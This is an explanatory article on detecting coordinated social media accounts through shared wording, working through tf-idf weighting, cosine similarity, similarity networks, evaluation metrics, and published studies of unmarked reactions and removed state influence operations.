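# Detecting coordinated accounts by shared wording, and what happens when language models paraphrase the posts

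## How shared wording between posts is measured

Coordinated accounts are social media accounts, run by people or software, that act together towards a shared aim. Researchers, platforms and governments often look for them by measuring how many words their posts have in common. Suppose ten accounts want to spread the claim that a charity diverted aid convoys at a border. On Monday all ten post the claim in one identical sentence, and a search for that sentence finds all of them. On Tuesday each account posts the claim in its own words, and the same search finds none of the new posts. The accounts are still acting together, but their posts now share fewer words, and many detection methods rely on counting shared words.

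Campaigns used to need people to reword their posts, but language models now do it for almost nothing. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) raised this possibility when GPT-2 was the prominent example. Experiments have to show how well the older measures of shared wording still work, and those experiments rely on a few formulas simple enough to work through by hand.

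### Coordination, automation and falsehood

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. The definition in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) also covers deceptive campaigns that conceal only their intentions. Meta's *Security threats* reserves the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for covert efforts in which fake accounts are central.

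The wording of such definitions can determine whether a platform acts against a campaign. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then stay away, which left the organisers with inflated expectations and empty seats. The stunt was plainly coordinated, but according to the survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against it as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, since it neither used fake accounts nor aimed to mislead Facebook's users.

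Coordination does not require automation. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues looked at bot scores, which estimate how automated an account is, for the coordinated groups in three of their case studies. In two of them, most of the accounts looked human.

Coordination does not require falsehood either. Fans of a sports team push the same slogan without anyone giving orders, and people who boycott a company repeat each other's phrases on purpose. Mannocci and colleagues treat authenticity and harm as separate questions because every combination occurs. Some participants in the Arab Spring hid their names to escape surveillance, while some hate groups coordinate openly. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) relied on the same separation in *TeleTwin* when they planted campaigns in Telegram data to test detection methods. They could invent every claim because the methods measure how channels act together,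 not whether their claims are true.

The platforms say they make a similar distinction. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) commits the company to acting on behaviour rather than on who the actors are or what they say, and Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic behaviour*, is "agnostic of content or ideology". High overlap in wording is therefore evidence of joint action or a common source, but somebody still has to read the posts to find out which it is and whether it matters.

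### Scoring a pair of posts

The first step is to collect posts, for instance everything that users wrote about the border in one week, and clean them. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023), which compared accounts from state campaigns on Twitter with ordinary ones, removed punctuation, emojis, web addresses and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). It also excluded posts of fewer than four words, because short texts added noise, and retweets, which are copies by design.

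Each post is reduced to a bag of words, a count of how often each word occurs, ignoring word order. Stanford NLP's *Dot products*, part of a textbook on information retrieval, gives the example of "Mary is quicker than John" and "John is quicker than Mary", which have the same bag.

With raw counts, two posts that share the word "aid" would look as alike as two posts that share the name of an obscure charity. The usual correction is a weight called inverse document frequency, or idf:

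idf(t) = ln(N / df(t))

Here N is the number of posts in the collection and df(t) is the number that contain the term t. A word that occurs in every post gets a weight of ln 1, which is zero, and rarer words get higher weights. The formula uses the number of posts that contain a word, not its total number of occurrences, because two words can occur equally often but differ in how well they indicate a post's topic. Stanford NLP's *Inverse document frequency* gives an example from a collection of Reuters news stories. "Try" and "insurance" each occur about 10,400 times, but "try" appears in 8,760 stories and "insurance" in only 3,997. Stories about insurance use the word repeatedly, so it is the better guide to what a story is about.

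Multiplying idf by tf, the number of times the term occurs in the post, gives the tf-idf weight:

w(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t))

The tf-idf vector of post d lists these weights, with one entry for every term in the collection. Most entries are zero because each post uses few of those terms.

Suppose the collection has 10,000 posts and Monday's sentence has five terms left after cleaning, each occurring once in the sentence.

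| Term | Posts that contain it | Weight | Weight squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| the charity's name | 10 | 6.91 | 47.72 |
| diverted | 20 | 6.21 | 38.62 |
| convoys | 100 | 4.61 | 21.21 |
| border | 500 | 3.00 | 8.97 |
| aid | 1,000 | 2.30 | 5.30 |

To compare two posts, the analyst computes the cosine similarity of their vectors:

sim(a, b) = Σ w(t, a) × w(t, b) / (√Σ w(t, a)² × √Σ w(t, b)²)

The numerator multiplies the two posts' weights for each term they share and adds up the products. Dividing by the length of each vector keeps a long post from scoring highly just because it has many words. Because tf-idf weights are never negative, the score runs from 0, for posts with no weighted term in common, to 1, for posts with the same terms in the same proportions.

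For two copies of Monday's sentence, the numerator is the sum of the last column, 121.82. Each vector has a length of √121.82, so the denominator is also 121.82 and the score is exactly 1. All 45 pairs among the ten accounts score 1.

An ordinary news post might also have five terms: "border", "aid" and three others that each occur in 100 posts. It shares only "border" and "aid" with Monday's sentence, so the top of the fraction is 8.97 + 5.30, or about 14.3. The news post's vector has a length of 8.83, which gives a score of 0.15. Without idf, two shared words out of five would have given 0.40, so the weighting lowers the score for two posts that share a topic and little else. In Monday's sentence the charity's name and "diverted" make up 71 per cent of the squared weight, so the scores of Tuesday's versions depend heavily on whether each writer keeps those two words.

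The formula varies slightly between studies. The base of the logarithm makes no difference, because changing it multiplies every weight by the same constant, which cancels in the cosine. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior integrating evidence from multiple indicators*, use ln(1 + N/df), so a term that everybody uses has a weight of about 0.69 instead of zero. The choice of collection matters more, because a campaign's own posts count towards df. If a campaign put the name of its invented charity into 1,000 of the 10,000 posts, the weight of the name would fall from 6.91 to 2.30, the same as "aid".

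### From posts to accounts

One pair of matching posts is weak evidence of coordination. Many news sites have a share button that fills in ready-made text, so strangers who press it post identical sentences. In *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation*, Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer (2020) checked how much this mattered in their data on the White Helmets, the Syrian rescue volunteers. For one recurrent headline, the text from the *New York Times* button appeared in eight tweets over more than 16 hours, no two in the same minute. Accounts that used an automation service posted a version of the headline three times as often, all within one minute.

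For this reason most methods count a match only if both posts fall within a time window. Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer used ten seconds, because most of the near-copies in their data appeared that soon after the original. Antonakaki and Ioannidis allowed six hours. Luceri and colleagues allowed a full year, mainly to keep the computation manageable, since even 10,000 posts make almost 50 million pairs. A narrow window suits accounts that one operator runs from one script. Campaigns that spread their posts over the day need a wider window, which also produces more coincidental matches. If an analyst cuts the day into separate hours, a post at 11:59 and its copy at 12:01 are not compared, so many studies let the windows overlap or open a new one at every post.

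The next choice is a threshold, the score above which two posts count as similar. Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer plotted how many pairs of tweets reached each level of similarity. As one would expect, the number fell steadily as similarity rose, but it began to climb again above 0.7, so they set the threshold there. Mannocci and colleagues find that most thresholds are arbitrary, and they warn against using a standard value across datasets, because the distribution of scores differs between them.

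With the matches in hand, the analyst builds a similarity network, a graph in which each node is an account and each link has a weight that expresses how alike the two accounts behave. Antonakaki and Ioannidis, whose accounts are Telegram channels, set the weight as

w(i, j) = c(i, j) / √(n(i) × n(j))

where c(i, j) is the number of matching pairs of posts between channels i and j, and n(i) is the number of original posts by channel i. Two small accounts that post 14 times each and match on four posts get 4/14, or 0.29. Two newsrooms that post 400 times each and match on 20 get 0.05. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried raw counts without the division, large news channels came out on top, because outlets that cover the same events inevitably publish similar posts.

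Another method compares whole accounts instead of single posts. It treats everything an account has written as one document, represents that document as a tf-idf vector, and takes the cosine between the vectors of different accounts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) links accounts this way, which can detect shared vocabulary as well as copypasta, the same text posted by many accounts with little or no change. The same calculation works for any behavioural trace, meaning one kind of recorded action on which researchers compare accounts. Reposts, links or hashtags can replace words, and the rare ones again get the most weight.

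These networks start out with many accidental links, so analysts remove the weak ones before they look for groups. Some keep only the strongest fraction; Pacheco, Hui and colleagues kept the top 0.5 per cent in a network of accounts that reposted the same tweets. Others require a minimum number of matches per account. A fixed cut-off ignores how easily very active accounts match by chance, as Silva and colleagues show with hashtags from a Cuban operation. Two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity, about 0.74. To estimate what chance would produce, the researchers in effect shuffled the record of who used which hashtag, keeping each account's activity and each hashtag's popularity. The less active pair reached 0.74 by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, and the very active pair more than 90 per cent of the time. Accounts that post a lot on one subject will resemble each other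 even if they have never been in contact, and the same is probably true when accounts are compared by their wording.

After pruning the network, analysts group the accounts that are still linked into clusters. The simplest method is to take connected components, which puts any accounts joined by a chain of links in the same group. If the network is still too dense for that, analysts use community detection, which looks for sets of accounts with more links among themselves than to the rest. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues recommend that a person then inspect each cluster, because the method does not indicate motive.

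### Other ways to compare two texts

Analysts can count pairs of neighbouring words as terms alongside single words, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis do. This keeps a little of the word order that a bag of words discards, and it makes coincidental high scores less likely.

Edit distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The White Helmets study uses a related matching algorithm, which finds the longest run of characters that two tweets share and then repeats the search on either side of that run.

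A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model produces from a text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The cosine between two embeddings estimates how similar the texts are in meaning (semantic similarity), whereas tf-idf measures how similar they are in wording (lexical similarity). Some models work across languages, so a post can match its translation. Thresholds for embeddings are not interchangeable with those for tf-idf, and they vary between studies: Luceri and colleagues used 0.7, *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) used 0.82, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis used 0.85.

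### Judging a detector

Whatever the text measure, the output is usually a ranking of accounts from most to least suspicious. Antonakaki and Ioannidis, for instance, score each channel by the sum of its five strongest links. To judge the ranking, researchers need to know which accounts belong to a campaign, so they use lists of accounts that platforms have removed or plant a campaign themselves. Accounts outside the campaign are called organic.

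Suppose a detector ranks the ten campaign accounts from the example together with organic accounts. It places 2 per cent of the organic accounts, perhaps news outlets that copy the same agencies, above all ten, and the rest below them. The table shows how this detector would score with a small number of organic accounts and with a larger number.

| | 10 campaign and 50 organic accounts | 10 campaign and 1,000 organic accounts |
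|---|---|---|
| Organic accounts ranked above the campaign | 1 | 20 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| False-positive rate, with the cut-off just below the campaign | 2% | 2% |
| Average precision | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Precision among the top 10 | 0.90 | 0 |

ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign account above a random organic one, and random guessing gives 0.5. The larger crowd has 10 campaign accounts and 1,000 organic ones, which make 10,000 pairs. The campaign account ranks higher in all but the 200 pairs that involve the 20 news outlets, so the ROC-AUC is 0.98. The false-positive rate is the share of organic accounts that the detector wrongly flags, and it depends on the score threshold the analyst chooses. Antonakaki and Ioannidis use the threshold that catches 80 per cent of the campaign accounts.

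Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign. Precision among the top K is this share for the K highest-ranked accounts, where K may be the size of the campaign or a round number such as 100. Average precision needs no cut-off. The analyst goes down the ranking, calculates the precision so far at each campaign account, and averages the results.

The detector is equally good in both crowds at telling a campaign account from an organic one, but the ten most suspicious accounts include nine campaign members in the small crowd and none in the larger one. ROC-AUC and the false-positive rate are both proportions of the organic accounts, so they do not change as the crowd grows, whereas precision depends on how many organic accounts outrank the campaign. On a platform with a million organic accounts, a detector with a 2 per cent false-positive rate wrongly flags 20,000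 of them. Silva and colleagues therefore report average precision and precision among the top 100 alongside ROC-AUC.

Campaign accounts are scarce in their data too, although less so than on a live platform. One Chinese operation has 699 accounts against 42,120 ordinary ones that posted on related topics at the time. The proportions change once the researchers drop accounts with too little activity to compare, because few ordinary accounts pass this filter. In one Venezuelan dataset, campaign accounts make up 8 per cent of the total before the filter and 82 per cent after it. Flagging every remaining account would then give a precision of 0.82 without any detection method, so a precision figure means little unless the proportion of campaign accounts is known.

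A low average false-positive rate can hide a high rate for one community. Antonakaki and Ioannidis compute the rate separately for each political perspective among their channels. They argue that a detector that flags one side's ordinary channels more often than the other's has learned to recognize politics rather than coordination.

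## Unmarked replies and reposts among ordinary users

Two posts can also share wording because one author read the other's post and responded to it. Twitter records the response if the user presses the reply or retweet button, but some people copy the text by hand or write a new tweet about something they saw in their feed. Barbosa, Cesar-Jr and Cosley (2016), in *Using Text Similarity to Detect Social Interactions*, looked for these unlabelled reactions with tf-idf. They studied everyday use of Twitter, so their results give some idea of how much wording people share when nobody has organised them.

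Researchers who study influence usually count only marked reactions. They use retweets to rank accounts by reach, or to estimate how likely a message is to pass from one person to the next. If everyone skipped the buttons equally often, the counts would be too low but comparisons between people would still be valid. Barbosa and colleagues suspected that some people skip them far more than others. A follower who always copies and pastes would then look like one who never reacts. Models that predict retweets could also be misleading, since an account's age might predict retweeting only because experienced users are more willing to press the button.

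### The feed window and the score

Barbosa and colleagues randomly picked 547 users who followed Barack Obama's account in December 2012 and had English profiles and recent tweets. They collected up to a month of tweets from each user and from everyone that user followed. They then dropped any user for whom more than a fifth of the tweets from followed accounts seemed to be missing. That left 449 users and 26,051 tweets, of which Twitter marked 5,209 as retweets and 4,192 as replies. The other 16,650 were unmarked, and most of them presumably responded to nothing in particular.

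For each tweet, the researchers defined a window of the last 100 tweets posted before it by accounts the user followed. This approximates what the user could have seen on opening Twitter. Of the marked replies, 82 per cent answered a tweet inside the window. The time a window covers depends on how busy the feed is. About 60 per cent of the windows covered an hour or less, while the average was 5.2 hours.

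The terms are words, hashtags and usernames, and the name of the account that posted a tweet counts as one of its terms. Each user has a separate collection, made up of all the tweets in that user's windows, so a word can be rare in one person's feed and common in another's. The score for a tweet t then takes two steps:

pair(t, f) = Σ w(term, f), over the terms that t and f share

score(t) = max pair(t, f) / max pair(g, g)

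f and g range over the tweets in the window, and w is the tf-idf weight. The numerator is the best match for t. The denominator is the total weight of the heaviest tweet in the window, so a user scores 1 only by reproducing that tweet.

Cosine similarity, by contrast, gives 1 to any exact copy. The five weights in Monday's sentence about the charity add up to 23.03, so a copy scores 0.58 if the heaviest tweet in the feed weighs 40, and 0.35 if it weighs 65. This lowers the scores of short tweets most. In the data, an exact retweet of a four-word remark scored 0.408, while one of a long joke about the alphabet scored 1.

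The paper gives the weights as tf × (1 − idf), which is almost certainly a slip. With that formula, a word that occurs in every tweet would have a weight of 1 and a word that occurs in 10 of 10,000 tweets would have a weight of about −5.8, so sharing a rare word would lower the score. Barbosa and colleagues used a function from the Python library scikit-learn, and its reference page, *sklearn.feature_extraction.text.TfidfTransformer*, gives tf × (idf + 1). With that formula, the rare word weighs about 7.8 and the common word still weighs 1. The common word's nonzero weight fits their remark that the function does not ignore a term that occurs in all documents.

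By default, the function also divides each tweet's weights by the length of its vector, and Barbosa and colleagues do not report whether they turned this off. If all terms weigh the same and the longest tweet in the window has 16 terms, a copy of a four-term tweet scores 0.25 without the division and 0.50 with it.

### What scored highly

| | Tweets | Mean score | Median score | Tweets at 0.384 or above | Share at 0.384 or above |
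|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 16,650 | 0.135 | 0.102 | 998 | 6.0% |
| Replies | 4,192 | 0.212 | 0.200 | 177 | 4.2% |
| Retweets | 5,209 | 0.384 | 0.287 | 2,408 | 46.2% |

Barbosa and colleagues set their cutoff at 0.384, the mean score of the retweets, and treated unmarked tweets that reached it as likely reactions. They found 998 such tweets, written by 129 of the 449 users (29 per cent). Twenty-seven users wrote more of these tweets than marked replies and retweets combined. Some of them had posted dozens or hundreds of tweets, so not all were beginners.

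The cutoff works badly for replies, which pass it less often than unmarked tweets do, because people seldom need to repeat the words they are answering. One user answered a tweet about putting bacon in a drink with a drawn-out "nice", and the pair scored 0.133. The replies that did score highly were mostly pasted copies, or messages in group conversations that listed the same six or seven usernames each time. One of those group messages had only two words of new text but scored 0.693 because the usernames matched.

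More than half of the retweets also fall below the cutoff, even though a retweet is a copy. Barbosa and colleagues read a sample and concluded that pairs below about 0.3 often shared only a topic, which suggests that the original tweet was not in the window. For example, the best match for a retweeted joke about a Facebook outage was a different remark about Facebook, with a score of 0.303.

Tamura, Tsugawa and Watabe (2025), in *Revisiting Information Diffusion Beyond Explicit Social Ties*, found in four Twitter datasets that people also find tweets outside the feed. Some users reposted a message even though they followed nobody who had already posted or reposted it. The further reposting users were from the author in the network of follows, the larger the share of such reposts. Tamura and colleagues argue that this share would be the same at every distance if private accounts and gaps in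 the records were the only cause. They suggest search, trending lists and outside websites as the likely routes. Checking only recent posts from the accounts a user follows would miss all of these.

### Checking the 11 per cent

Barbosa and colleagues conclude that the reply and retweet functions miss at least 11 per cent of reactions. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Revealing social networks' missed behavior* (Barbosa Neto, 2017), repeats the figure, which is slightly too high. The 998 missed reactions are 9.6 per cent of all 10,399 reactions, marked and missed, and equal 10.6 per cent of the 9,401 that Twitter marked. In one passage the researchers also apply the 11 per cent to the unmarked tweets, where the correct figure is 6.0 per cent.

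A bigger problem is the claim that "at least" 11 per cent of reactions are unmarked. The cutoff would have missed 72 per cent of the reactions that Twitter marked. If it missed unmarked reactions just as often, they would make up about 28 per cent of all reactions, the same as their share of the 3,583 tweets that passed. If only half of the 998 unmarked tweets that passed were real reactions, the share would drop to 5 per cent. So 11 per cent is a middling guess, and the data do not show that it is a minimum.

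Nobody recorded which of the unmarked tweets were reactions, so Barbosa and colleagues could not count their errors directly. They do not report scoring each user's tweets against a stranger's feed, which would have shown how many pass the cutoff by chance. For the 3,455 marked replies whose target was in the window, Twitter's data identified the tweet that the user had answered, but they do not report how often the best match was that tweet.

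The 2012 paper *Dark Retweets*, by Azman, Millard and Weal, examined 2.3 million tweets that contained links and classed 12.86 per cent of the retweets as "dark", meaning that they bypassed the usual conventions. The share rose to 24.7 per cent when the paper included links so popular that Twitter's search had cut off the results. In the breakdown of this larger figure, every dark retweet is a reply that carried the same link as another tweet, and Twitter had marked 44 per cent of them as replies. The two categories for copies without any marker came out at zero, because finding those would have required an analysis of the text. The study therefore measured replies that shared a link, not unmarked copies, and the closeness of 12.86 to 11 is a coincidence.

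Taxidou, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Information Diffusion and Provenance of Interactions in Twitter*, collected 3,909 tweets from an academic conference, ISWC 2015. Twitter had marked 2,359 of them as retweets, quotes or replies. Text similarity turned up another 192 that seemed to derive from earlier tweets, or 7.5 per cent of the two groups combined. In 87 per cent of these 192, the user had credited someone by hand with "RT", "via" or the @ sign, so a plain search for those markers would have found most of them without a similarity score.

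### When both people copied a third

A high score cannot show whether one tweet prompted the other or both authors took the words from somewhere else. Barbosa and colleagues print examples that show how often this common-source problem can arise. They list ten unmarked tweets with their best matches, drawn at random from across the range of scores, and six are above the cutoff. In two of the six, the user names the matched account and repeats its words, which is plainly a reaction. In three, both accounts had copied a third account's words: a Reuters flash about Egypt's president leaving his palace (which scored 0.920), a White House tweet, and the news that the jazz musician Dave Brubeck had died. The sixth, about a basketball trade, addresses someone other than the matched tweet's author, so it may be a reply to that person instead.

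The three middle cases are not simply mistakes. The user who reposted the Reuters flash may have seen it through the matched account or by also following Reuters. Either way, the user reposted a tweet without using the retweet button, so the repost belongs in a count of unlabelled reactions, although a study of influence might credit the wrong account. Strangers who press the same share button on a news site, however, have not reacted to a tweet at all.

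Outside sources of this kind are common. In *Information Diffusion and External Influence in Networks* (2012), Myers, Zhu and Leskovec fitted a model of how links to web pages spread to a complete month of Twitter data. They attributed 71 per cent of the volume to spread between users and 29 per cent to events and media outside the network.

Taxidou, Lieber and colleagues (2018) came closest to a direct test in *Web-scale Provenance Reconstruction of Implicit Information Diffusion on Social Media*, when they returned to the conference tweets with a stricter threshold. They read all 81 unmarked pairs with a tf-idf cosine of at least 0.7. In 29 pairs, the same person had posted twice, to correct a tweet or to promote something again. In 25, one person seemed to have reacted to another. The remaining 27 showed no sign of a connection beyond the conference, so the researchers attributed them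 to the event itself. About half of the pairs by different people therefore had a common source, even though the texts were nearly identical.

That proportion is probably too high for ordinary feeds. People at a conference sit through the same talks, and in 26 of the 81 pairs neither user followed the other, whereas Barbosa and colleagues compared users only with accounts they followed. Taxidou and colleagues also based their classification on clues such as mentions, follows and later likes, and did not ask users what had prompted their posts. They say that without ground truth they cannot tell how many reactions the threshold missed.

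### Embeddings and human judgement

Later work on unmarked copying has moved from shared words to sentence embeddings. Vistak, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels*, searched 98 channels for posts that someone had copied with small changes instead of forwarding. They tuned their cosine similarity cutoff on 3,215 pairs they knew to be hidden forwards. A cutoff of 0.98 caught 81.0 per cent of these, 0.985 caught 76.4 per cent and 0.99 caught 69.6 per cent. Raising the cutoff from 0.98 to 0.99 reduced the number of matched pairs in the whole collection from 35,092 to 19,095. They chose 0.985 but do not report how many of the matched pairs were false.

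A pilot study compared three embedding models on 16 pairs of posts that looked related but were not copies. The average similarity was 0.33 with one model and about 0.75 with the other two. This difference between models is one reason embedding thresholds vary so much between studies.

Vistak and colleagues split the channels into 41 that regularly carried pro-Russian disinformation narratives and 57 others. Only 0.35 per cent of marked forwards passed between the two groups, against 2.1 per cent of unmarked near-copies. Chains of up to three near-copies connected 54 per cent of the possible pairs with one channel from each group, while chains of up to four marked forwards connected 2 per cent. Some of the extra links are surely hidden forwards. Others may join channels that took the same text from a news agency, and a similarity of 0.985 cannot distinguish the two.

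Neither Vistak and colleagues nor Taxidou and colleagues ran tf-idf and embeddings on the same posts. The nearest comparison is in *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents* (2023), which linked news articles to the public documents they cover. Tf-idf did better than two kinds of embedding, possibly because the links depended on technical phrases that the embeddings captured poorly, but it could not link an article to a document when they had no words in common. This advantage should carry over better to copied posts, which keep their distinctive phrases, than to replies, which often share no words with the post they answer.

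Research on group chat has human labels showing which messages are replies, which Barbosa and colleagues lacked. For *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement* (2018), annotators marked which earlier message each new one answered. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was a little above 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so even people who read the whole conversation sometimes disagree about who is answering whom. *Findings on Conversation Disentanglement* (2021) adds that a single chat message may be too short to assign to a conversation from its text. The best simple approach in that study combined a language model with hand-built features.

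### From reactions to coordination

Searches for coordinated accounts also use a window, a weighting that favours rare words, and a cutoff, but they need a different window. Barbosa and colleagues based theirs on what one reader could have seen. Accounts in a campaign need not follow each other, so these searches limit the time between posts instead.

A reaction also has a direction, because the later tweet responds to the earlier one, and researchers studying influence need to know which is which. Accounts that post from one script may do so in any order, and the first to post has not influenced the rest, so the links in a similarity network usually have no direction.

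Whether a common source makes a match false depends on what the analyst is looking for. When an analyst is counting reactions, two users who independently copied the same text are a false match. An analyst looking for a campaign wants to find accounts that share a script, so the false matches are ordinary people who reacted to a post or quoted the news. Researchers who plant a simulated campaign know the source in advance, but an analyst on a live platform does not, and two accounts posting from an operator's script can get the same score as two repeating a Reuters news alert.

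## Tests on accounts that platforms removed

To test whether a detector can tell an operator's script from a shared news alert, researchers mostly use accounts that Twitter removed. In October 2018 the company began publishing the tweets of accounts it had suspended and attributed to governments, and the archive grew to more than 141 datasets from 21 countries. Tests use these accounts as positives and organic accounts as controls.

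The control group has to discuss the same things as the campaign, or the detector may only learn to recognise a subject. Luceri and colleagues used controls that other researchers had collected by searching Twitter for the campaigns' hashtags. Those researchers kept people who were active in the same period and collected up to 100 tweets from each person for every campaign. The campaign side had about 9,700 accounts and 49 million tweets, and the control side had about 159,000 accounts and 13 million tweets, or roughly 5,100 tweets per campaign account and 80 per control. An account with thousands of tweets has far more chances to match another account than one with 80, so the detector may be partly responding to the amount of data on each account.

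Hashtags are also a rough way to find comparable people. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of control group and warns that a hashtag can draw in a conversation much broader or narrower than the campaign's. If the controls discuss many subjects, a campaign would look unusually uniform simply because its accounts stick to one. If the conversation is too narrow, the controls could be mostly activists for the same cause and so look coordinated themselves.

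### What the archive leaves out

Twitter never fully explained how it identified the accounts. If it found some of them because they posted the same text, testing a measure of shared text on them is partly circular, and campaigns that varied their wording are more likely to be missing from the archive. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, thought many more campaigns were probably still running on Twitter, some behaving in ways that the archive does not record.

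Coordinated accounts that Twitter missed can also end up in the control group, where flagging them counts as a false positive. Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, note that this would make their own scores too low. Circularity would make the scores too high, and nobody knows the size of either error.

Smith and colleagues also tried to reproduce how rare campaign accounts are on a live platform. They collected the public tweets on four topics, ranging from 114,000 tweets about Black Lives Matter in June 2016 to 2.5 million about Hong Kong in spring 2020. They then added tweets on the same topics from operations that Twitter had removed. Campaign accounts made up 0.05 to 0.3 per cent of all accounts. They looked for groups of accounts that used the same hashtags and also showed warning signs, such as an empty profile,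 very frequent posting, or a tweet of more than six words that several accounts had repeated more than ten times.

The scores here are areas under the precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision. The method scored 0.90 on tweets about Xinjiang, 0.63 on Hong Kong, 0.31 on the 2020 US presidential debates and 0.13 on Black Lives Matter. With the warning signs alone, the scores were 0.41, 0.13, 0.01 and 0.006, in the same order. Guessing would have scored 0.002 on Black Lives Matter, so copied text and the other warning signs did little to expose the Russian accounts in that conversation.

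### Tf-idf on words and tf-idf on actions

Many of these studies apply tf-idf to an account's actions instead of its words. Pacheco and colleagues applied it to reposted tweets about the White Helmets. In another case study, they applied it to posting times, dividing the calendar into half-hour slots and linking accounts that kept posting about cryptocurrencies in the same slots. Some clusters of linked accounts were pushing up the price of a coin, apparently so that its holders could sell.

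Suppose a collection has 10,000 accounts, and the ten accounts spreading the charity story all repost an obscure tweet that nobody else reposts. They also repost a celebrity's tweet, as do 990 other accounts. The obscure tweet gets a weight of ln(10,000/10), or 6.91, and the celebrity's tweet gets 2.30. Any two campaign accounts have a cosine similarity of 1, while a campaign account and a fan who reposted only the celebrity's tweet have a similarity of 0.32. When the ten accounts reword the charity story on Tuesday, none of these numbers changes, because the calculation does not use the words of their own posts.

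In their survey, Mannocci and colleagues list the methods of several dozen studies. The ones that use tf-idf mostly apply it to reposts, links or mentions, so a paper that reports good results "with tf-idf" may contain no evidence about shared vocabulary. Studies of wording more often count identical posts, which according to the survey severely limits what they can find. Others compare embeddings, runs of matching characters or sets of words.

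Pacheco and colleagues conjectured that a campaign would keep its hashtags even if software paraphrased the rest of its posts, because it chooses them to reach a particular audience. They tested a method that links accounts using the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. In tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections, they found 1,809 such accounts. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent President Trump a tweet on a user's behalf whenever somebody died from gun violence. Pacheco and colleagues give the app as an example of software that publishes paraphrased text. Software was therefore rewording posts at scale before language models made it easy. The hashtag method finds open advocacy as readily as deception.

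Comparing accounts by their actions, such as reposting and sharing links, can also miss coordination. An account that writes only original posts leaves no reposts to compare. Many links in Twitter's archive are shortened versions whose destinations no longer exist, so Vargas and colleagues had to compare the links as written. Two accounts that shared the same article through different short links therefore did not match.

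### Operations from six countries

Luceri and colleagues tested operations from China, Cuba, Iran, Russia and Venezuela, and from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates as one group. The accounts were active between 2010 and 2020, before language models could write posts cheaply. The researchers built five similarity networks for each country or group. Four used tf-idf on actions: reposting the same tweets, reposting the same accounts within seconds, sharing the same links, and using the same sequence of hashtags.

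For the fifth network, which compared text, Luceri and colleagues turned each tweet into a sentence embedding and linked two accounts if at least one pair of their tweets had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. The results therefore apply to semantic similarity, not to tf-idf on words.

The first test used the usual approach, which removes weak links and flags any account that still has a link. With settings from earlier studies, text similarity had a ROC-AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Tuning the cutoff raised it to 0.52. The other four traces scored between 0.53 and 0.61 with the earlier settings and between 0.62 and 0.72 after tuning.

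The 0.7 cutoff explains some of this. It came partly from the White Helmets study, which had applied it to runs of matching characters. Two tweets that share only a subject can have an embedding similarity of 0.7, and tuning raised the cutoff to 0.95. The inherited settings were too loose for text but too strict for most of the other traces.

Luceri and colleagues then ranked accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts linked to many well-connected accounts. This raised precision by 0.42 on average across traces and countries, while catching about the same share of campaign accounts. The older approach flags any account that closely resembles one other, but two unrelated accounts can be that similar by chance. Centrality favours accounts that resemble many others, even if each resemblance is weak. The table shows each network's results with this ranking.

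| Operations from | Campaign accounts in the text network | ROC-AUC, text | ROC-AUC, reposts | ROC-AUC, links | ROC-AUC, all five traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 73% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Venezuela | 77% | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Russia | 90% | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Egypt and UAE | 81% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Iran | 64% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| China | 32% | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

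When the researchers ranked accounts by centrality, text similarity, which had looked useless, did nearly as well as reposts and links. Text similarity averages about 0.80 over the six rows, and reposts and links average about 0.82 each. Some of the improvement may come from the difference in tweet counts, since an account with thousands of tweets will collect more links than one with 80.

The share of removed accounts in the text network is a poor measure of detection by itself, because organic accounts can be in the network too. The network contained 90 per cent of the Russian accounts and 73 per cent of the Cuban ones, but it separated the Cuban accounts from ordinary users much better than the Russian ones. The Chinese accounts were hard to find by text on either measure. Hashtag sequences, which Pacheco and colleagues expected to survive paraphrase, averaged only about 0.7 and captured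 17 per cent of the Chinese accounts and 25 per cent of the Iranian ones.

The researchers combined the five traces by connecting two accounts if any of the five networks connected them. The combined network averaged 0.83 and included at least 84 per cent of the accounts in every country. The network based only on shared links did almost as well on average but fell to 0.66 for Iran. Even within one operation, the accounts that shared links were often different from those that copied text, so a single trace missed many of them. But for Egypt and the UAE, the combined network did worse than four of the five traces did separately.

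A classifier trained on labelled accounts, using each account's position in the combined network, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.94 and a precision of 0.96. Campaign accounts made up 39 per cent of the Egypt and UAE data but less than 1 per cent of the Venezuelan data, so it is hard to estimate precision on a live platform from an average over the six countries.

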